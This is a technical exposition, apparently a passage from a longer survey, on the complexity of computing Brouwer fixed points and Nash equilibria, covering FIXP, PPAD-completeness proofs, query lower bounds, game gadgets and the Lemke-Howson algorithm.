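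The definition does not depend much on the choice of gates. Adding gates for square roots or higher roots leaves FIXP unchanged, and so does removing all gates except addition, multiplication and maximum. But as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts, the class equals PPAD if the maps must be piecewise linear. The circuits can then add, take maxima and multiply by constants, but not multiply two variable quantities. On each linear piece, a fixed point solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so some fixed point has a short exact description.

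With multiplication, even a crude strong approximation seems harder to find than anything in PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis compare it with the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether √d_1 + … + √d_r ≤ b for given whole numbers d_1, …, d_r and b. Nobody has shown that polynomially many digits are always enough to decide this. Even short sums can be very close, as with √5 + √6 + √18 and √4 + √12 + √12, which differ by less than 0.000005. An algorithm can solve the problem with polynomial memory, but whether it is even in NP has been open since the 1970s.

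Etessami and Yannakakis proved that square-root sum reduces to strong approximation in FIXP, even if the fixed point is unique and the allowed error is any constant below 1/2. A proof that strong approximation is in PPAD would therefore also solve that old problem. PPAD-completeness concerns weak approximation. The best upper bound they give for FIXP is polynomial space.

### From a map to a colouring

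To show that Brouwer is in PPAD, Etessami and Yannakakis reduce it to Sperner's problem in k dimensions. They first enclose the cube in a large simplex, the k-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and extend F to the simplex by pulling outside points back into the cube before applying F. This extension creates no new fixed points. After rescaling, each point of the simplex has k + 1 nonnegative coordinates x_0, …, x_k that sum to 1.

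The grid consists of the points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/n. The reduction colours each grid point with the smallest i such that the map lowers coordinate i. Some coordinate must fall unless the point is fixed, because the coordinates sum to 1 both before and after the map is applied. A fixed grid point gets the index of its largest coordinate, or the smallest such index if there is a tie. A coordinate that is 0 cannot fall, so a point with x_i = 0 never has colour i, which is the boundary condition in Sperner's lemma.

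By the lemma, some small cell has corners of all k + 1 colours. For each i, the cell has a corner where coordinate i does not rise. Any point y in the cell is within 1/n of that corner, so if the map is L-Lipschitz on the simplex, it raises coordinate i at y by at most (L + 1)/n. Since this holds for every i and the rises and falls cancel, no coordinate falls by more than k(L + 1)/n. If n is at least k(L + 1)/ε, every point of the cell is therefore a weak ε-fixed point.

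For example, with k = 2, the rotation that sends (x_0, x_1, x_2) to (x_1, x_2, x_0) has only one fixed point, the centre (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). On the grid with n = 3, the centre has colour 0. The point (0, 2/3, 1/3) goes to (2/3, 1/3, 0), which lowers coordinate 1, so it has colour 1. Similarly, (0, 1/3, 2/3) has colour 2. These three points form the only small triangle with all three colours. The grid is so coarse that the map still moves one corner by 2/3. The rotation has L = 1, so the guarantee is 4/n, which is 0.001 for n = 4,000.

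The fixed point is a corner of the triangle in this example, but in general the reduction gives only a weak approximation.

The dimension k can be part of the input, because each cell has only k + 1 corners and can be described by a starting corner and an order of the coordinates. Etessami and Yannakakis determine the direction of the walk by comparing the order of the colours on the face between two cells with the order of the coordinates in the cell's description. The walk leaves the cell through the face if the two orders, as permutations, have opposite parity, and enters through it if they have the same parity.

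### From a colouring to a map

The reverse reduction turns a colouring into a displacement field, which assigns to each point the direction and distance it moves. Start with a triangle of side n whose grid points have colours 0, 1 and 2 and obey Sperner's condition. Let h = 1/n, and move each grid point as follows:

- Colour 0 lowers x_0 by h and raises x_1 by h.
- Colour 1 lowers x_1 by h and raises x_2 by h.
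- Colour 2 lowers x_2 by h and raises x_0 by h.

A grid point of colour i has x_i ≥ 1/n, so its displacement keeps it inside the triangle. Between grid points, the reduction interpolates linearly from the displacements at the three corners of the surrounding small triangle. The resulting map F is 3-Lipschitz for every n. A circuit can compute F at a point by finding the small triangle that contains it, running the colouring circuit at the three corners and interpolating.

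Let a_0, a_1 and a_2 be the total weights of the three colours at some point. They add up to 1, and F changes the coordinates of the point by h(a_2 − a_0), h(a_0 − a_1) and h(a_1 − a_2). If the weights are all 1/3, these changes are zero and the point is fixed. Now suppose the small triangle containing the point has no corner of colour 2. Then a_2 = 0, so the first coordinate falls by h·a_0 and the third rises by h·a_1. Since a_0 + a_1 = 1, at least one of these changes is h/2 or more. The same argument applies if another colour is missing. Any point that F moves by less than 1/(2n) therefore lies in a triangle with all three colours.

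Chen and Deng's 2006 proof that Sperner's problem is PPAD-complete in the plane thus carries over to Brouwer. The two-dimensional problem is PPAD-complete with a constant L and an ε of order 1/n, where n can be exponential in the size of the circuit.

### Dimension and accuracy

In two dimensions, ε has to be that small for the problem to be hard. If the grid spacing is ε/(L + 1), the grid point nearest to a true fixed point is a solution, so an algorithm can find one by trying all of the about ((L + 1)/ε)^k grid points. When k is fixed and L and 1/ε are at most polynomial in the input length, the number of grid points is polynomial too. But with k = 100, L = 3 and ε = 1/10, it is about 10^160.

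As the dimension grows, the problem can therefore be hard even when ε is much larger. The folding construction of Chen and colleagues works for grids of many shapes besides those of side 7. The m bits that specify a point can be split into two coordinates of m/2 bits each, three of m/3 bits each, or about m/3 coordinates of three bits each, which gives a grid of side 8. They conclude that the difficulty depends on the number of cells, not on the grid's shape or dimension. Their construction also shows that the continuous problem is hard when ε is an inverse polynomial.

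Rubinstein (2014), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved the stronger result that, for some fixed ε > 0 and some fixed Lipschitz constant, it is PPAD-hard to find a point that the map moves by at most ε in every coordinate. The reduction turns a graph with 2^m nodes into a map in 2m + 2 dimensions.

The first step is to draw the graph on the corners of a cube with 2m + 1 dimensions, so that each step along a path changes only one bit. A corner has the form (u, v, b), where u and v are strings of m bits and b is a single bit. An edge from x to y becomes a path from (x, x, 0) to (y, y, 0):

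- With b = 0, the path changes v from x to y, one bit at a time.
- It then sets b to 1 and changes u from x to y, one bit at a time.
- Finally it sets b back to 0.

For instance, an edge from 000 to 100 passes through (000, 000, 0), (000, 100, 0), (000, 100, 1), (100, 100, 1) and (100, 100, 0). Different paths never meet, and running S and P a few times gives the next and previous corner. A path in this cube ends exactly where a path in the original graph ends.

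The second step adapts a construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. It adds one dimension, called "up", and divides the solid cube into subcubes of side 1/4. In one layer, the subcubes away from the boundary stand for the corners (u, v, b), and the paths become tubes through neighbouring subcubes. Outside the tubes, nearly every point in this layer moves up by a small constant distance. On a face where a tube passes from one subcube to the next, the direction of movement depends on the distance from the centre of the face:

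| Distance from the centre | Direction of movement |
|---|---|
| 0 | Forwards along the path |
| 1/32 | Towards the centre |
| 1/16 | Backwards along the path |
| 1/8, at the edge of the face | Up |

The map interpolates between these distances. Each direction in the table is perpendicular to the next, so no mixture of neighbours comes close to zero. If the map went directly from forwards to backwards, the two displacements would cancel halfway and create an unwanted fixed point. Where a path ends, the tube meets a face where the map moves every point up. Directly above the centre of the tube, moving towards the centre means moving down, so the interpolation passes through zero and creates a fixed point. The given start of the graph is an exception, because there the flow enters the tube from above and nothing cancels.

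None of these distances shrinks as m grows, so ε can stay constant. The next table compares the three hardness results.

| | Dimension | Subdivisions per side | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Deng's planar result | 2 | Exponentially many | Exponentially small |
| Chen and colleagues | Grows | Constant, such as 8 | Inverse polynomial |
| Rubinstein | Grows | 4 | Constant |

Rubinstein's theorem concerns points where the function barely moves any coordinate. It might be easier to find a point where the function barely moves most coordinates but may move a small fraction of them by any amount. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that a problem of this kind is still PPAD-hard. Its input is a system of simple equations, each of which computes one number from at most two others, possibly in a loop, and a solution may violate a small constant fraction of the equations. This conjecture,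 known as PCP for PPAD, was still open in 2026. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) assumes it to prove a hardness result for matching markets, and *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) assumes it to show that certain equilibria are hard to find with inverse-polynomial accuracy.

### Counting queries

Scarf gave the first practical algorithm for approximate fixed points in the 1960s, and guessed that its typical running time was polynomial in the number of variables. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* (full version 1989) that every algorithm that relies on evaluating the map takes, in the worst case, a number of steps exponential in both the number of digits of accuracy and the dimension.

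Let M be the Lipschitz constant of the displacement F(x) − x. In two dimensions, Hirsch and colleagues showed that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to M/ε. In each fixed dimension k above 2, they left a gap between a lower bound with exponent k − 2 and an upper bound with exponent k. Chen and Deng (2008), in *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point*, closed it. For every fixed k ≥ 2, the number of queries grows in proportion to (M/ε)^(k−1). Apart from rounding, their explicit bounds on this number Q are

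¼ · (M/(2^13 · k² · ε))^(k−1) − 1 ≤ Q ≤ 8 · (M/ε)^(k−1),

provided that M/ε > 192k³ and 1/ε > 4k.

When k = 2, M = 1 and ε = 2^−100, the lower bound is 2^83 − 1, or about 10^25 queries, which would take about 300 million years at a billion queries a second. The upper bound is 2^103, or about 10^31 queries. Trying every point of a grid with spacing 2^−100 would take about 10^60. The best method therefore uses far fewer queries than exhaustive search, but the number is still exponential in the bits of accuracy. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) accordingly describes general-purpose methods as not qualitatively better than brute force in many black-box settings.

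For the upper bound, Chen and Deng choose a grid with spacing ε/M and label each point with a coordinate that moves by more than ε and the direction in which it moves. The displacements of neighbouring grid points differ by at most ε, so their labels cannot have the same coordinate with opposite directions. A halving search like the one for Sperner's problem then finds a solution.

The lower bound comes from a game in which one player asks questions to find the end of a path in a k-dimensional grid and the other answers them. A question about a point on the path reveals the path only as far as the next point. The second player can choose the path as the questions arrive, and can keep the end undecided for (s/256)^(k−1) questions on a grid with s points per side. Chen and Deng build a displacement field around the path and interpolate it across small cubes. Evaluating the resulting map at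 one point takes up to 2^k values of the field, which is a constant factor when k is fixed.

Randomness doesn't help much. Chen and Deng cite a proof by Chen and Teng that the exponent for randomised algorithms on the discrete grid is also k − 1. For quantum algorithms, they report a lower bound with exponent (k − 1)/2 and an upper bound with exponent k/2.

An algorithm needs more queries to find a fixed point if it must send them in a limited number of batches and sees the answers only after each batch. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) proves that in k dimensions, with a constant number r of batches, the number of queries grows as 1/ε raised to the power k^r(k − 1)/(k^r − 1). In two dimensions, this exponent is 2 for a single batch, the same as for exhaustive search. It falls to 4/3 with two batches and 8/7 with three, and approaches 1 as the number of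 batches grows.

*The Mystery Deepens* points out that query lower bounds have been much harder to prove for Tarski fixed points than for Brouwer fixed points.

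## Nash equilibria in games with several players

Nash derived his theorem from Brouwer's, so finding an approximate equilibrium is no harder than finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point. Papadimitriou defined PPAD largely to settle whether finding an equilibrium is any easier, and conjectured that it is not. The answer took over a decade, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for four or more players. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Chen and Deng, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon extended the result to three players with different proofs. The proof below is from the 2009 journal version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, which covers three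 players.

### Approximate equilibria

A game in normal form has a table that lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and the players randomise independently. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by more than ε by changing only their own strategy. In a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of the payoff from that player's best action.

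Suppose one of your actions always gives a payoff of 1 and the other always gives 0. If you play the worse action with probability 0.01, your expected payoff falls by 0.01, which a 0.01-Nash equilibrium allows. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε below 1, you cannot play the worse action with any positive probability.

Every well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues turn an ε-Nash equilibrium into a well-supported one by deleting each action whose payoff is more than ε + √ε below the player's best, then rescaling the remaining probabilities. Each player uses such actions with total probability below √ε, since otherwise the player could gain more than ε by switching to the best action. Deleting them therefore changes the other players' payoffs only slightly. With three players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the result is well-supported with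 an error of √ε(√ε + 9). An error of 10^−6 becomes about 0.009, so the original equilibrium needs roughly twice as many digits of accuracy as the well-supported one, plus a few more.

The error is unavoidable because the probabilities in an exact equilibrium may be impossible to write as fractions. In a two-player game, once we know which actions each player uses, the remaining conditions are linear and have a rational solution. With three players, an expected payoff contains products of two opponents' probabilities, and the solutions can be irrational. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) cites three-player games with whole-number payoffs where every probability in the only equilibrium is irrational. In some four-player games, one cannot even write the equilibrium probabilities using roots of whole numbers.

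The search problem therefore takes a payoff table and an ε, and a solution is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A short solution always exists, since rounding the probabilities of an exact equilibrium gives one. As with weak approximation of Brouwer fixed points, a solution may be far from every exact equilibrium.

### Nash's map

To show that the problem is in PPAD, Daskalakis and colleagues use the map in Nash's own proof. Consider a player with s actions who plays action j with probability x_j. Let U_j be the expected payoff of action j against the other players' current strategies, and let U be the player's current expected payoff. The gain from switching to action j is g_j = max(0, U_j − U). Nash's map replaces x_j by

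y_j = (x_j + g_j) / (1 + g_1 + … + g_s),

and does the same for every player at once. Actions that pay more than the current average become more likely relative to the others.

At an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the map leaves every probability unchanged. Conversely, suppose the map leaves every probability unchanged. At least one action the player uses pays no more than U, because U is an average over the actions in use. The gain of that action is zero, so the map divides its probability by 1 + g_1 + … + g_s. Since the probability stays the same, all the gains must be zero, and the player has no better reply.

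In matching pennies, which Alice wins if the coins match, let her show heads with probability 1/2 and Bob with probability 3/4. Heads then pays Alice 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 and tails pays −1/2, while her current average is 0. Her gains are 1/2 and 0, so her new probability of heads is (1/2 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Both of Bob's actions pay 0 against a fair coin, so he does not change. Applying the map again and again gives:

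| Applications of the map | Alice's probability of heads | Bob's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last row is the first with heads and tails exchanged, so after four more steps the players are back where they started. They have circled the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) without getting any closer to it. Repeating Nash's map is therefore not a method for finding equilibria, even in a game this small, although the map's fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

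Two estimates make the map usable in a reduction. First, for r players and payoffs of at most u, the map is Lipschitz with constant 1 + 2urs(s + 1). Second, a point that the map barely moves is an approximate equilibrium, although the displacement has to be much smaller than the error allowed in the equilibrium. For example, with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, a displacement of at most 2 × 10^−6 guarantees a 0.01-Nash equilibrium.

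The remaining step resembles the walk through Sperner's triangle. Daskalakis and colleagues divide the space of mixed strategies into small cells and label each grid point with a player and one of the actions that player uses with positive probability. They choose the pair whose probability falls most under the map, or rises least if none falls. A walk devised by van der Laan and Talman starts where everyone plays their first action and stops at a cell whose corners include a label for every action of one player. The probability of the labelled action does not rise at any of those corners, so none of this player's probabilities can change much anywhere in the cell, as in the reduction from Brouwer to Sperner. The other players' probabilities also change little, because the label marks the largest fall among all players. Polynomial-time algorithms can compute the next and previous cells, which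 gives an instance of End-of-the-Line.

### Networks of players

The hardness proof must turn any Brouwer map into a game. It starts with a graphical game, a network of players in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. In normal form, a game with 100 players and two actions each requires 100 · 2^100 numbers, or about 10^32. If each player has at most three neighbours, 16 numbers per player are enough.

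Each player in the network has two actions, 0 and 1, and represents a number by its probability of playing 1. Daskalakis and colleagues build small groups of players, called gadgets, in which one player's number equals a given function of the others' numbers in every equilibrium.

The addition gadget has two input players A and B, an output player C, and a helper W, with numbers a, b, c and w. C receives 1 for playing the opposite action to W, and 0 for playing the same action. W's payoffs are as follows.

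| A plays | B plays | W's payoff for playing 0 | W's payoff for playing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 if C plays 1, otherwise 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 if C plays 1, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 if C plays 1, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 if C plays 1, otherwise 0 |

On average, W gets a + b for playing 0 and c for playing 1. If c were larger than a + b, W would always play 1. C's best reply would be always to play 0, making c = 0, which is not larger than a + b. If c were smaller than both a + b and 1, W would always play 0 and C would always play 1, making c = 1, which contradicts the assumption that c is smaller than 1. Hence c = min(a + b, 1) in every equilibrium. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, C plays 1 with probability 0.5. W must then play 0 and 1 with equal probability, because C would otherwise strictly prefer one of its actions.

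In a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium, the same argument shows that c is within ε of the correct value. The payoffs of A and B do not depend on W or C, so A and B can be outputs of other gadgets. Changing what W earns for playing 0 gives other operations:

| Operation | W's payoff for playing 0 | Value of c |
|---|---|---|
| Constant t, between 0 and 1 | t | t |
| Copy | 1 if A plays 1 | a |
| Subtraction | 1 if only A plays 1, −1 if only B does | max(a − b, 0) |
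| Multiplication | 1 if both A and B play 1 | ab |

Multiplication works because the players randomise independently, so A and B both play 1 with probability ab.

### Comparisons that fail near equality

Comparing a and b, the probabilities that players A and B play 1, requires only one new player, D. D earns 1 for playing 0 when A plays 1 or for playing 1 when B plays 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoffs of actions 0 and 1 are therefore a and b, so D plays 1 if a < b and 0 if a > b. If a = b, D can play 1 with any probability. In an approximate equilibrium, this is true whenever a and b differ by at most ε.

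No gadget can avoid this. Suppose one always produced 0 when a = b. Let B always play 1, and make A copy D. If a < 1, then D plays 1 and A copies it, so a = 1. If a = 1, then D plays 0 and A copies it, so a = 0. The game would therefore have no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem.

The same kind of loop produces irrational equilibria. Suppose the game multiplies D's number d by a copy of itself and compares the product with 1/2. D is the output of that comparison, so D plays 1 if d² < 1/2 and 0 if d² > 1/2. The only consistent value is d = 1/√2. Daskalakis and colleagues extend this to the roots of any polynomial that is negative at 0 and positive at 1. Bubelis had already shown in the 1970s that any algebraic number can appear in an equilibrium.

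### A circuit made of players

The proof starts from a three-dimensional version of Brouwer's problem, in which a cube is divided into small cubes of side 2^−m and a circuit assigns each small cube one of four colours. The map moves the centre of a small cube by α = 2^−2m in the direction of increasing x, y or z if its colour is 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and by −α in all three directions if its colour is 0. The colours on the boundary ensure that the map moves points inwards. A solution is a corner where small cubes of all four colours meet. A construction much like Papadimitriou's tubes shows that finding one is PPAD-complete.

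Three players, X, Y and Z, represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. The rest of the network performs this calculation:

1. It extracts the first m bits of each coordinate. For x = 0.7, a comparison with 1/2 gives the bit 1, and subtraction leaves 0.2. Comparing 0.2 with 1/4 gives 0, comparing it with 1/8 gives 1 and leaves 0.075, and so on.
2. It runs the colouring circuit on these bits, using a player for each logical gate.
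3. It adds the displacement for the resulting colour to a copy of each coordinate, and forces X, Y and Z to equal the results.

Errors do not build up in the second step. For example, the player for an OR gate earns 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it earns 1 if at least one input plays 1 and nothing otherwise. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, one action earns 1/2 more than the other, so for ε < 1/4 the output is also exactly 0 or 1.

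The third step requires the coordinates to equal themselves plus the displacement, which itself depends on the coordinates. The displacement must therefore be zero at any equilibrium. None of the four colours gives a displacement of zero, so no equilibrium can occur where all the bits are computed correctly.

Near the boundary between two small cubes, some comparison has nearly equal inputs, so its output need not be 0 or 1. The gates may then produce any displacement, including zero. A zero displacement could occur between two cubes that both have colour 1, which would create an equilibrium far from any solution.

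### Averaging over nearby points

Daskalakis and colleagues deal with this by repeating the calculation at many nearby points and using the average displacement. The points are (x + iα, y + jα, z + lα), where i, j and l each run from −20 to 20. This gives 41³ = 68,921 points, a number that does not grow with m. Since α is 2^−2m, the cluster is much smaller than one of the small cubes when m is large.

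With ε = α², the 41 values of each coordinate are far enough apart that at most one lies too close to a boundary for its bits to be reliable. Each such value of x, y or z makes the results at 41² points unreliable. So at most 3 · 41² = 5,043 of the results are unreliable, and at least 63,878 are correct.

In an equilibrium, the displacements must average to zero in each coordinate, apart from errors of order ε. The unreliable results contribute at most 5,043α to the total, so the correct ones must add up to at most about 5,043α in absolute value, which is less than a fifth of 63,878α.

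That is possible only if all four colours occur among the correct results. Suppose colour 1 is missing. Then nothing raises x, so colour 0, which lowers x, must account for fewer than a fifth of the results. More than four fifths then have colour 2 or 3, so one of these colours accounts for more than two fifths. That colour raises its coordinate by more than two fifths, while colour 0 lowers it by less than a fifth, so the total is above a fifth. The same argument works if colour 2 or 3 is missing. If colour 0 is missing, nothing lowers any coordinate, and the most common of the other colours contributes at least a third to its coordinate.

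So four colours occur within a tiny region, and the small cubes with these colours meet at a corner near (x, y, z) that is a solution. A separate check rules out equilibria very close to the surface of the large cube, where additions and subtractions may hit the limits 0 and 1. Reading the first m bits of the coordinates therefore solves the original Brouwer instance. This proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in graphical games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Elkind and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-action games where each player has at most two neighbours.

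### From a network to three players

The network has many players, so its normal form would be exponentially large. The last part of the proof therefore replaces the network with a game in which a constant number of delegates act for all the original players.

Two players in the network get different colours if one affects the other's payoff, or if both affect the payoff of a third. Each player has at most three neighbours, so ten colours are enough. Each colour has a delegate, whose action is to name a player of that colour and choose 0 or 1 for that player. If the other delegates name all the players who affect the named player's payoff, the delegate earns what the named player would have earned in the network. Otherwise this part of the delegate's payoff is zero.

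Delegates might prefer to name only players with high payoffs. To prevent this, Daskalakis and colleagues number the players of each colour, pair up the delegates, and make each pair play a version of matching pennies in which one delegate wins a large amount from the other if both name players with the same number. Each delegate must then name all their players with almost equal probability, since the other could exploit any strong preference.

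The delegate's choice between 0 and 1 does not affect that side game and depends only on the network payoffs, multiplied by the probability that the other delegates name the right players. This probability is the same for both actions, so an action is better for the delegate exactly when it is better for the named player. We recover a player's strategy as the probability that the delegate chooses 1, given that the delegate names that player. If each colour has 30 players and a player's payoff depends on three others, the probability of naming the right players is about 1/27,000, and ε must be smaller by the same factor, which is still a polynomial loss.

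Reducing ten delegates to three requires a new gadget. The helper in the addition gadget depends on both inputs and the output, so these four players need four different colours. Daskalakis and colleagues build a gadget in which one player has three actions and represents two numbers. The probability of one action is an eighth of an input, and the probability of another is an eighth of the result. The helper then depends on two players instead of three. The new gadget's error is up to 81ε, still a constant multiple of ε. By inserting copies between gadgets, they can colour the whole network with three colours.

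A separate reduction turns any normal-form game with a fixed number of players into a network of this kind, so a fast algorithm for three players would also work for any larger fixed number. The folding also shows why exact equilibria of three-player games can't always be written in rational numbers. Folding the network for 1/√2 gives a three-player game with rational payoffs. If that game had an equilibrium with only rational probabilities, the strategies recovered for the network would be rational too, but 1/√2 is irrational.

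Daskalakis and colleagues consider the result important mainly for conceptual reasons: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." This argument concerns games in general. The hard examples were built to simulate circuits, and an equilibrium may be easy to find in games with more structure. For anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many others choose each action but not on who they are, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, provided the number of actions is bounded.

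### Dimension

The dimension of a Nash problem is the number of probabilities that describe everyone's strategies. With r players and s actions each, this is rs, or r(s − 1) if we leave out one probability per player, since each player's probabilities add up to 1. Even a three-player game has a 597-dimensional space of strategies if each player has 200 actions.

If both r and s are fixed, algebraic algorithms can find an equilibrium to any required accuracy in polynomial time, because the equilibrium conditions are a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in a fixed number of unknowns. Brouwer's problem is PPAD-complete even in the plane, because the circuit that computes the map can be of any size. A game with few players and few actions has only a short payoff table, so the proof puts the circuit into the additional dimensions. Each gate becomes one or more players in the network, and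 their actions become actions of the three delegates. Only three of the network's probabilities represent the original point in the cube.

A PPAD-hardness proof for the Tarski problem couldn't simply give each gate a coordinate in the same way. A coordinate that computes NOT falls when its input rises, which violates monotonicity. Any such violation counts as a solution to the problem.

Dimension also affects how small ε must be in the hardness proofs. Daskalakis and colleagues start from a three-dimensional cube, so their proof needs an exponentially small ε. Chen, Deng and Teng start from their high-dimensional version of Brouwer's problem, which gives hardness even for two players when ε is only an inverse polynomial.

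### Larger errors

For networks with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the exact threshold below which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium becomes hard is known to be ε = 1/2. If every player chooses each action with probability 1/2, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by changing strategy, so finding a 1/2-Nash equilibrium requires no search. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that Deligkas and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for every fixed ε below 1/2. For well-supported equilibria, the problem is hard for every fixed ε below 1. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) uses another result by Deligkas and colleagues, for networks in which a player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour. In these networks, the problem is hard for every constant ε below 1/12, even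 with two actions and at most three neighbours per player.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, the problem is still PPAD-hard for networks of the same kind even when a constant fraction of the players may violate the ε condition. An OpenAI preprint cited by Deng and colleagues proved that conjecture in 2026.

When the number of players is constant but the number of actions grows, the best known polynomial-time algorithm for three players finds a (1/2 + κ)-Nash equilibrium for any fixed κ > 0. The known guarantees worsen as the number of players increases, and approach the trivial value of 1. Deng and colleagues give evidence that this worsening is unavoidable. They turn a game G into a game H with a larger but still constant number of players, such that even a crude approximate equilibrium of H gives a good one of G.

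Each player of H submits a list of t combinations of actions from G, one per round. In each round, a filtering rule scores the current combinations by how well their actions would do in G against the current mixture. It then reduces the total weight of the lists to a fixed fraction q < 1 of its previous value, leaving the weight of a list unchanged if its current combination scores highly enough. A player's payoff is 1 if the rule never reduces the weight of their list, and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most q^t.

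If nearly all the weight in some round lies on combinations with almost the highest score, the mixture gives a good approximate equilibrium of G. If this never happens, a list with the highest-scoring combination in every round would almost certainly survive. Any player could then earn nearly 1 by submitting that list, while the average player earns almost nothing. This is impossible in an ε-Nash equilibrium when ε is a constant below 1 and t and the number of players are large enough, so at least one round must give a good approximate equilibrium of G.

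To conclude that H is hard, Deng and colleagues assume PPAD-ETH, which is stronger than the assumption that some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. PPAD-ETH states that solving End-of-the-Line with circuits of size N takes time 2^N, up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent. Combined with a theorem of Rubinstein, it implies that for every fixed ε below 1 there is a constant number of players for which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude refuted the corresponding hypothesis for SAT, but their algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH allows.

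## Nash equilibria in two-player games

The proof for three players left the two-player case open, and in 2005 there were good reasons to expect it to be easier. A two-player game is also called a bimatrix game because it is described by two payoff tables, one for each player. Unlike some three-player games, it always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and a linear program can find one once we know which actions each player uses. If each player has s actions, trying every combination takes about 2^(2s) linear programs, which is slow but always finds an exact equilibrium.

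A zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, can be solved in polynomial time with a single linear program. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng describe how general two-player games had closely followed the history of zero-sum games. In both cases, a proof that equilibria exist was followed a decade or more later by a finite algorithm, and then by examples on which that algorithm takes exponential time. A polynomial-time algorithm for general two-player games seemed to be the next step. The hardness proof for three players also relied on colouring a network with three colours, and nobody could make it work with two.

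### The Lemke-Howson path

Lemke and Howson published their algorithm in 1964. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) explains it with the following game. Alice chooses action 1, 2 or 3, and Bob chooses action 4 or 5. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob plays 4 | Bob plays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Alice plays 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
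| Alice plays 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each of the five actions is either unused or a best reply to the other player's strategy. The algorithm picks one action, say 2, and ignores this condition for it. It starts from an artificial point where neither player plays anything, so that every action is unused, and then takes these steps:

1. Alice plays 2. Bob's best reply is 5.
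2. Bob plays 5. Alice's best reply is 3.
3. Alice moves probability from 2 to 3. She stops when she plays 2 with probability 3/5 and 3 with probability 2/5, because 4 is then as good for Bob as 5.
4. Bob moves probability from 5 to 4. He stops when he plays 4 with probability 1/3, because 2 is then as good for Alice as 3.

Action 2 is now a best reply, so the condition holds for all five actions and the players are at an equilibrium.

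At every stop before the end, exactly one action is both unused and a best reply. The path arrived by making it one of these, and it continues by giving up the other, so there is only one way forward and one way back. The path therefore can't return to a point it has visited, for the same reason as the walk through Sperner's triangle. (This assumes that the payoffs have no accidental ties, which a tiny perturbation can remove.)

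The other equilibria are also ends of paths. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One end is the artificial start and the rest are equilibria, so the number of equilibria is odd. The example has three. In the second, Alice plays 1 and Bob plays 4. In the third, Alice plays 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and Bob plays 4 with probability 2/3. If we again ignore the condition for action 2, a path joins these two equilibria.

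End-of-the-Line also needs a direction, which von Stengel obtains from the sign of a determinant. The determinant's columns are the constraints that hold with equality at the current point, in an order fixed by the actions. The sign shows which neighbour comes next, without any record of where the path began. Each step only requires solving linear equations, so polynomial-time algorithms can compute the next and previous points. This puts finding an exact equilibrium in PPAD, as Savani and von Stengel (2004) note in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game*. Papadimitriou had the Lemke-Howson path in mind when he defined the class.

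### How long the path can be

The only choice in the Lemke–Howson algorithm is which action to ignore. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed games with s actions per player for which every choice leads to an exponentially long path. The longest path grows in proportion to φ^(3s/2) and the shortest to φ^(3s/4), where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For s = 200, φ^(3s/4) is about 10^31.

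These games are easy to solve by trying combinations of actions, because their only equilibrium uses every action and an algorithm can try that combination first. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed games in which the players have different numbers of actions, for which this method also takes exponential time on average. But *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) warns against concluding from such examples that equilibria are infeasible to compute, because the underlying polytopes are numerically brittle.

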